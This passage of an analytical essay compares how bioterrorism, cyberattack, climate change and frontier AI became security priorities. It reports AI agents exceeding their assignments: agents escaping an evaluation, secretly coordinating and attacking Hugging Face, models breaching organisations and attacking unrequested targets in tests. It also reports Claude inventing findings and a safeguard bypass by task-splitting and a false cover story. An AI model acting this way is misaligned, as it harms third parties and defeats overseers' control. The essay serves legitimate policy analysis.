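Officials were also raising the alarm. The same month the novel appeared, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that this much anthrax would kill half the population of Washington. Wright calls this a wild overestimate even under the best conditions for an attacker, and Cohen did not mention how hard it is to produce anthrax in a usable form and spread it. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told Clarke to frighten Cabinet members so that they would want to act. Clarke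 responded in March 1998 by putting about forty senior officials through a simulated outbreak of an engineered virus. They learned that the government would not know how to respond, but the exercise did not address whether terrorists could make the virus.

Clinton met seven experts that April. Clarke had chosen them with advice from Lederberg, Young and Venter, who all took part, and nearly everyone in the group agreed that the threat was large and immediate. They proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years. One was an executive at a vaccine company that wanted a smallpox vaccine contract, and Venter, whose business was gene sequencing, pressed for federal support for it. Wright reports that all but one of the seven eventually benefited from biodefence contracts through companies they worked for or advised. However, Lederberg had been warning about biological warfare since the 1960s,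 so a later financial interest can't explain why he first believed in the danger.

### Biodefence spending before and after the anthrax letters

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 62, which made Richard Clarke the national coordinator for counterterrorism. The health department's budget for defence against bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999 and about $278 million in 2000, before a bioterrorist attack had killed anyone in the United States. Clarke noted in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999) that the department had become part of the national security apparatus for the first time.

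In September and October 2001, just after the 11 September attacks, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians, killing five people. Federal biodefence spending then rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to billions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* gives a total of over $36 billion across 11 departments and agencies, only 2% for preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. President George W. Bush requested $8 billion for 2007. By comparison, the government spent $1.24 billion in 1999 on defence against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons combined.

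The increase also lasted. Sell and Watson (2013) put the civilian biodefence budget for 2014 at $6.69 billion, more than a decade after the letters.

### Leitenberg's case and the replies

The best-known critic of this policy was Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland. At the Senate hearings on the Tokyo attack, he argued that the cult's failure despite its wealth showed how hard biological weapons are for small groups, and that states posed the greater threat. He developed the argument for the US Army War College in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). He wrote that the government had appropriated almost $30 billion within four years with virtually no analysis of the threat.

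The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had made a similar complaint in 1997 and 1999. Leitenberg (2006) added in *Bioterrorism, hyped* that most of the money was being spent on the wrong danger, because a repeat of the 1918–19 influenza pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people.

Some who disagreed with Leitenberg pointed to the possible consequences of bioterrorism. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist called it the world's "greatest existential threat" and wanted a research effort larger than the Manhattan Project. A critic on the blog Security Debrief objected to Leitenberg's statement that "four guys in a cave" would never make biological weapons from scratch. The word "never" goes beyond the evidence. American forces in Afghanistan found that al-Qaeda had spent several years trying to acquire such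 weapons, although its efforts failed. The attacks of 11 September also undermined sceptics' old assumption that terrorists do not want to kill very large numbers of people.

Supporters of the spending also argued that it would be useful even if no attack came. Sell and Watson assign 88% of the 2014 budget to programmes that also had other goals, such as public health. A 2004 biodefence law let regulators authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency, and they used this power for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. This is a good defence of much of the spending, but it doesn't show that officials judged the terrorist threat correctly.

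Leitenberg's most serious charge is that people exaggerated the risk "systematically and deliberately". The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes this with approval, but the record only partly supports it. Berger and Clarke used fear on purpose, and Cohen's figure was badly wrong. But Berger said that Clarke had scared him too, and most of the leading advocates seem to have believed what they said. By Rosenberg's definition, much of what they said was therefore threat emphasis rather than threat inflation.

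The anthrax letters don't fit either side's account well. Scientific American reports that the FBI alleged the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the threat came from inside the biodefence programme. A government technologist told Congress in 2007 that the growth in poorly supervised laboratories had increased the risk of an epidemic.

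In 2008, a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It considered biological weapons the easier kind to obtain. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* describes the forecast as arguably unsubstantiated. The date passed without a mass-casualty biological attack.

If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 2% a year, there would still be about a 60% chance of 25 years without one. At 10% a year, that chance would be only about 7%. The quiet record is therefore strong evidence against predictions that a catastrophe would come soon, but it does little to show whether a small annual risk justified the spending.

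### Cyberattack

In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. The film, like *The Cobra Event*, drew on expert advice. Its screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about the security of military networks since 1967.

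In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting government computers. It also covered sensitive unclassified information. Congress agreed that the computers needed protection, but members objected to an intelligence agency supervising civilian systems. The Computer Security Act of 1987 instead gave that work to the civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

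In June 1997 an NSA team tested the Pentagon's defences in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team got into important military networks within days, using tools that anyone could obtain. It only simulated its attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines. The exercise was strong evidence that the networks were vulnerable, but it could not show that an enemy intended to attack them. It was also secret, and the critic George Smith complained in 1998 that officials kept citing it while outsiders could not check their account.

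A few months after the exercise, a presidential commission on critical infrastructure reported that it had found no evidence of an impending cyberattack that could cripple the country, but it recommended action because dependence on computers was growing. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon systems. Officials first suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. The incident confirmed that the systems were weak and showed how easily officials could misidentify an attacker.

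Clinton signed PDD-63, on protecting critical infrastructure, in May 1998, together with the bioterrorism directive. PDD-63 set up a coordination office in the Commerce Department, expanded the role of a new FBI centre and encouraged companies to share information about threats. Clarke, who had drafted both directives, became responsible for coordinating both policies. Much of this work moved to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and the military set up Cyber Command in 2010. In 2018, 34 years after Reagan's directive, Congress created a dedicated civilian agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its budget soon reached about $3 billion a year.

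The Swiss political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty studied the first part of this history in *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* (2008), combining securitisation theory with research on how people frame problems and how issues reach the political agenda. She found that cyber threats became an established security issue even though the disaster that officials described had not happened. In her account, officials spoke of a threat to the nation, but the government took few exceptional measures and relied mostly on technical standards, police work and voluntary cooperation with the companies that owned the infrastructure.

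She based her conclusion on what was public at the time. In 2015, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported, using documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the government had secretly expanded warrantless surveillance of international internet traffic in 2012 to look for hackers.

Later events supported the general warning about cyberattacks, but no publicly known attack has caused deaths on the scale suggested by the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor", in use since 1991. Hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malicious software that caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained access to infrastructure networks to prepare to disrupt them in a future crisis.

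### Climate change

Eleven retired American generals and admirals published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* in April 2007 through CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy. They called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought, floods and food shortages would worsen instability in already fragile places. Their military background gave them credibility with people who might have dismissed the same claim from environmentalists.

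The scientific evidence for warming was strong, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had called warming unequivocal that February. The evidence that warming would lead to wars and threats to the United States was weaker, because governments, economies and old conflicts also affect whether people fight.

No single event did for climate change what the Tokyo attack had done for bioterrorism. The CIA opened a climate centre in 2009 and closed it in 2012. President Barack Obama ordered agencies in 2016 to take climate change into account in national security planning, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017. The 2020 election brought another change in policy. In January 2021, a week after taking office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14008, which put climate change at the centre of foreign policy and national security, gave a climate envoy a seat on the National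 Security Council and commissioned an intelligence estimate.

US intelligence agencies published their estimate on climate change in October 2021. They judged that climate change would increasingly worsen risks to American interests up to 2040, and they expected tension between countries over who should cut emissions and pay for the cuts. They named 11 countries of particular concern, including Afghanistan, India, Iraq and Pakistan. They had only low to moderate confidence in their assessment of how the physical effects would harm US security. The Pentagon sought about $3 billion for climate-related work in its 2023 budget. The government's much larger climate spending came through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, an ordinary tax and spending law. Biden never declared the national climate emergency that activists wanted.

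Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, he declared a national emergency over energy rather than climate, to speed up production of oil, gas and other fuels. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment that March left out climate change, which had been in these reports for years. No new scientific finding explains the change. The planet was still warming, and 2024 was the hottest year on record.

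Research on conflict supported a modest version of the officers' claim. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues published the judgements of 11 experts who often disagreed with one another. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but thought poverty and weak government mattered far more.

### The three cases compared

| | Bioterrorism | Cyberattack | Climate change |
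| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the claim | Scientists and officials, later the president | Computer scientists and security officials | Retired officers, later two presidents |
| Evidence at the time | Large state programmes and one cult's failed attempts | Exercises and real intrusions, but no crippling attack | Strong on warming, weaker on conflict |
| What opened the way | Tokyo attack, then the anthrax letters | *WarGames*, Eligible Receiver and the 1998 intrusions | Elections |
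| Body and money | National coordinator in 1998; billions a year after 2001 | Coordination offices in 1998; CISA in 2018, about $3 billion a year | Short-lived CIA centre and White House posts; about $3 billion sought for 2023 |
| Later evidence | Five deaths in 2001, no mass-casualty attack | Frequent and costly attacks, no mass deaths | Continued warming, a limited effect on conflict |
| Security status | Lasting | Lasting | Reversed in 2017 and 2025 |

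Climate change had the strongest evidence of the three threats, but not the most secure place among national security priorities. Its weak point was the link to national security, but the link between Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks and millions of American deaths was no firmer. The Cato Institute's argument about interest groups explains the difference better than the strength of the evidence does. Biodefence and cybersecurity brought contracts to companies and new work to agencies, and few organised groups stood to lose. Cutting emissions threatened the oil, gas and coal industries, which had powerful allies. Bioterrorism and cyberattack also involved human enemies, while the officers who warned about climate change had no enemy to name.

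### What case studies cannot show

Researchers neglect failed warnings, and this affects these cases too. Writers choose bioterrorism and cyberattack as examples largely because the people who warned about them succeeded. Even climate change, a partial failure, got further than most issues do. These cases therefore can't show how often such campaigns work.

No one can know what would have happened without advocates such as Lederberg. The anthrax letters might have led to a large biodefence budget even if he had never spoken to a president, but Congress might have spent the money differently without the ready-made plans for stockpiles and research that he and his allies had supplied.

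Between 1990 and 1994, most of the same people made much the same case and got almost nothing, which suggests that warnings alone were not enough. Japan's government treated the Tokyo attack as a crime, improved police and fire service measures, and did not even outlaw the cult. This suggests that the attack alone was not enough either, although Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, including their military roles.

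The cases are also less independent than they look in a table. All are American, and Clarke drafted the directives for two of them. Much of the evidence about who persuaded whom comes from memoirs and interviews, in which participants have reason to exaggerate their influence. The intelligence that officials saw is often still secret, so a decision that looks like the result of a novel or a film may have had better or worse grounds than the public record shows.

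## Test results and incidents: the evidence officials were shown

Officials who worry about frontier AI can test the models, whereas advocates of biodefence had to argue from a calculation about anthrax and the failures of one cult. Britain's AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. But two of the most widely repeated claims in 2026 came from a general's private remark and a three-page statement by security agencies, neither of which included data.

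### A simulated attack on a company network

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too sensitive for wide release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model had completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025.

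Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

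The three complete runs pull that average up. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much better than the older model. With only ten attempts, three successes are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But AISI capped how much computing each attempt could use, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which was true in the simulation but often isn't elsewhere. AISI's network had no defenders watching it and lacked the defensive software that many companies use, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it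 access to the network, so the test could not show whether the model would get in from outside or attack without being told to.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access to them. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

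In May, a newer version of Claude Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI was already building harder tests with active defences.

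Some evidence also came from real software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies were looking for flaws to repair, and finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Still, their results suggest that the model's skill extends beyond artificial tests. Officials had good evidence that AI models were rapidly getting better at hacking, but much weaker evidence about how much damage this would do to organisations that defend themselves.

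### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments have also warned that models could help untrained people with dangerous biology. The best models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory procedures, which supports the worry, but a person with a correct answer still has to do the laboratory work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do that work.

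The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The participants received no instruction except safety training and a general lesson in using AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

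The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is used in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
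| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core completion rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The trial found no significant difference on its main measure. Nearly everyone failed to complete the sequence, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI making a novice anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to complete it.

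The AI group did make somewhat more progress. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They call the benefit modest, but an official planning for the worst plausible case might not describe the top of that range as modest.

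The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

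The trial is a poor guide to the most dangerous case. Its participants were novices, so it provides no evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist. The test was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also had less practice with the models, and weaker models, than someone planning real harm could have. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by October 2026, so the best experimental evidence is more than a year behind the technology.

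Hong and colleagues also observe that policy discussions had relied mainly on theoretical projections until then. Governments had named biological misuse as a leading AI risk before anybody had run a trial of this size. This doesn't make them wrong, and the trial, which was the best available test, gave them no clear reason to increase or drop their concern.

### What the NSA told Senator Warner

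On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a hearing that AI companies should have to submit new frontier models for testing before release. In support, he said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes the remark at greater length. Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic" and uses the break-in to argue for a law, warning against relying on voluntary tests when the next company might have a "less ethical" chief executive.

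Warner probably said this at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing that morning, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The four listed witnesses came from a technology trade association and three research organisations, so nobody from the NSA was there to question. The public therefore had only a senator's recollection of a private conversation. In the published versions, Warner did not identify the systems, explain what access Mythos had at the start or say what counted as breaking in.

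The Economist then quoted the sentence in an article about American restrictions on Anthropic's models, and it spread over the weekend of 20 and 21 June. Some of the retellings contained small errors that all made the claim bigger or firmer:

- Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, kept "almost all" in the text but lost the "almost" in the headline.
- Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, called it Senate testimony from an Intelligence Committee hearing. The Economist passage he reproduced mentions neither testimony nor a committee hearing.
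- Henderson, in *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours*, dated the exercise itself to 11 June, the day Warner spoke about it.
- Social media posts announced that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

The NSA had not confirmed the claim, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted at the time that no government agency had backed it. Mike Belshe, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, publicly called the "NSA confirms" version false.

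Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes Shashank Joshi, the defence editor who wrote the Economist article, as saying that it would be a mistake to read the sentence literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out such caveats. His reading was also an inference, which he qualified with "surely" and "I think".

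The correction, like the claim before it, was then stated with more certainty as it was repeated. Several outlets said the NSA had run an authorised red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Straight Arrow credits this to International Business Times, not to any official. Virtual Uncle adds that the NSA used replicas of its networks, but presents this only as the credible reading and notes that Warner's remark does not include the word "test".

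An exercise is still by far the most likely explanation. The NSA had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for selected partners, and a senator would be unlikely to thank God for the company if its model had been used in a hostile intrusion. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so the testers probably started with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain. If so, the result would resemble AISI's, which also assumed access to the network. If Mythos got in without such help and past active defences, the result would be much more alarming than anything AISI found. Rudd presumably knows which happened, and Warner may too.

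On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The known record points to Amazon's finding of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, as the reason, though some writers used the remark to explain the order. In August Warner and four other senators wrote that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that older Claude models and freely available Chinese ones could already do what Amazon had described. If that is right, the evidence for the strongest measure of the summer was rather weak, unless officials also had secret evidence such as Rudd's. The order also made independent checks harder, because it cut AISI off from the models.

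### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They predicted that frontier AI would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the NSA.

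The agencies used "months" to describe when AI would transform what attackers and defenders can do, and they made no forecast about who would have access. Much of the later coverage, however, was about when dangerous models would reach the public. CyberScoop, for example, reported that the agencies thought such models were "months away" from being publicly available. That is a more specific claim than the one the agencies signed, though it is reasonable as CyberScoop's own prediction, since CyberScoop puts open models only six to eight months behind the leading companies.

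NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* went further, reporting that models might "breach and overwhelm" government and business defences within months. It also attributed the statement to the alliance's oversight council, although all six signatories help run cyber security agencies.

The agencies gave no test results, incidents or intelligence to support their warning. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) described the text as "light on details" and mostly a restatement of basic advice, such as fixing faulty software quickly and keeping systems offline where possible. CyberScoop said the guidance had barely changed in decades. The agencies acknowledged that the recommended actions were "not new" but said they "are now urgent".

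The warning may be right even though the advice is old. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, prompt repairs matter more than before, and AISI's May results are consistent with the agencies' sense of how fast things are changing. But outsiders can't check the forecast that AI would exceed the industry's expectations, because the agencies did not say what those expectations were. The signatures are good evidence that senior officials in five countries were worried, but the statement gives readers almost no way to judge whether the worry was justified.

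Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from matching American frontier AI. The agencies had not mentioned China in their warning. Garbarino accepted that frontier AI was an urgent security matter, but he replaced a danger from hackers in general with a danger from one rival state. Securitisation scholars who treat the audience as an active participant would expect a change like this.

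### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the AISI tests, the biology trial and the Five Eyes warning, the danger came from people using AI, but in July an AI developer's own models carried out an attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered a cyberattack, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that the attackers were probably its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), which it had been running in an internal evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

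METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to learn how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers.

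The breach clearly meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, since the agents acted against their developer's intentions. The evidence is mixed on the second half, whether anybody could reliably stop them. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what they were doing, but the attack had ended a week earlier, and the victim had noticed it before OpenAI did. The agents were in an evaluation of hacking, and they apparently had a narrow goal connected with it. Sceptics can fairly see a badly contained test, while people who are more worried can reply that hundreds of agents cooperated in a real attack that nobody had asked for.

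On 30 July Anthropic announced that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April, and that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured. Because human error contributed, the breaches are weaker evidence of loss of control than a model breaking out of its test would be. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

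That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but this time the targets belonged to the government.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported these later cases themselves, and outsiders can't know how many others a developer has missed or kept quiet. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 could be due to more capable models, to developers searching their records after the Hugging Face attack, or to both. Anthropic's incidents began in April but became public only after that attack, so announcement dates are a poor measure of how fast the problem was growing.

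A government test soon provided better-controlled evidence. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, before its release and with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In a full simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because both models were tested, the comparison does not depend on what a company chooses to disclose. However, ordinary customers don't get Astra without its safeguards, and no real organisation was harmed.

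### From misuse to loss of control

In April, AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and measured how far the model got. By September, it was also counting the attacks that a model carried out without being told to. Even a high score on the first kind of test is evidence only about misuse, because a person orders the attack. Evidence of loss of control requires observing what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack, and the July breach was a prominent example outside a laboratory.

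American politicians responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach. In a letter published on 4 August, Senator Warner and four other senators called it a "dramatic example" of the risks (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They stressed that OpenAI's models had escaped their testing environment and acted without instructions, and wrote that the federal government "cannot be passive". In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). In June, by contrast, the Five Eyes agencies had written only about malicious actors and adversaries, and the Commerce Department had been concerned with who could use a model.

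The breach gave people a specific incident, with a victim, to point to when discussing loss of control, a danger many had considered hypothetical. The Tokyo attack had done roughly the same for bioterrorism. Both were limited as precedents. Aum Shinrikyo showed that a group wanted to kill with germs, but not that it could. Although OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems could coordinate a real attack without orders, they did not show that such systems would pursue a large goal of their own or resist a determined effort to shut them down.

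The older worries persisted alongside concern about loss of control. The senators' August letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), moves straight from the escape to the government's restrictions on who may use American models. In November, officials' public comments on AI and security were again about software flaws. After a string of technical failures at banks, technology companies and government agencies, an internal NSA network for sharing classified information went down on 17 November, and many people suspected an attack.

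Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied it the same day. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reports that he blamed system repairs and upgrades, and said AI had made it quicker to find the flaws that needed repair. Warner agreed in the *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) that there was no sign of an attack.

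Clayton also chaired the White House's AI task force, so he had some reason to let the public believe in an AI-powered attack to raise the issue's standing. He reassured people instead, which counts a little against the idea that security officials always gain from alarm. But intelligence chiefs also have an interest in the public trusting their networks, and both men still said AI had strained the country's computer systems by finding more flaws than operators could comfortably fix at once.

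## Company statements: AI developers as sources of the threat claim

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical" for hacking, the top level on a danger scale that OpenAI wrote itself. On 3 September, it began supplying the model to selected customers. The same day, it published *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models and related support for essential services.

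Frontier AI developers make the technology and hold most of the evidence about it. Before a release, AISI can test only the models that companies hand over. In 1998, one of the experts who advised President Clinton on bioterrorism was an executive at a company that wanted a vaccine contract, but the company had not created the disease, and the government's own biologists could check the executive's claims.

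Officials and companies also need each other more than before. Davutoğlu argues in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that the leading developers used to present themselves as neutral laboratories working for humanity, but that this image is becoming hard to sustain as agencies seek early access to models and consult executives about the risks.

### The espionage report of November 2025

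Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

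The attackers built a system that divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless individually, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then explored the networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: moving from exploration to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software.

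Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but did not explain how it reached that figure. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would put Claude's share of the time at about 96%. But a person decided to attack, so the operation appears far more autonomous when measured by hours worked than by who was in charge.

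Security specialists quickly objected to Anthropic's report. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders recognise the same intruder. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a wider disagreement about how autonomous the operation was.

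The most serious problem is the lack of traces that would have let other companies search their own networks and test Anthropic's account of who was responsible. But parts of the report don't fit the "marketing stunt" description, because a company that only wanted to impress customers would have had good reason to leave them out. Anthropic disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also admitted that a simple false story had got past its safeguards.

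The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's claims about things outside its own records. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, but said the case probably reflected what was happening with other companies' models too. It also argued that defenders needed Claude because attackers could misuse it. That may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells Claude.

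The report reached politicians before anyone outside the company had checked it. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape the rules for their own benefit.

### Holding a model back

A company can also make a claim about danger by refusing to release a product. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, outside researchers had built a similar model. Critics saw the episode as publicity, while supporters saw it as useful practice for when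 a model really would be dangerous.

Anthropic had much better evidence for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use it to find and repair flaws in important software. According to R&D World (2026), the roughly 50 partners included Microsoft, Apple and Google, and the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

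A security expert with inside knowledge of Glasswing called the warnings hype in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*. He summed up Anthropic's message as "we created a very scary thing" that only a trustworthy company would hold back. Anthropic replied that repairing flaws takes time after a new model finds them, and that the programme provided some of that time.

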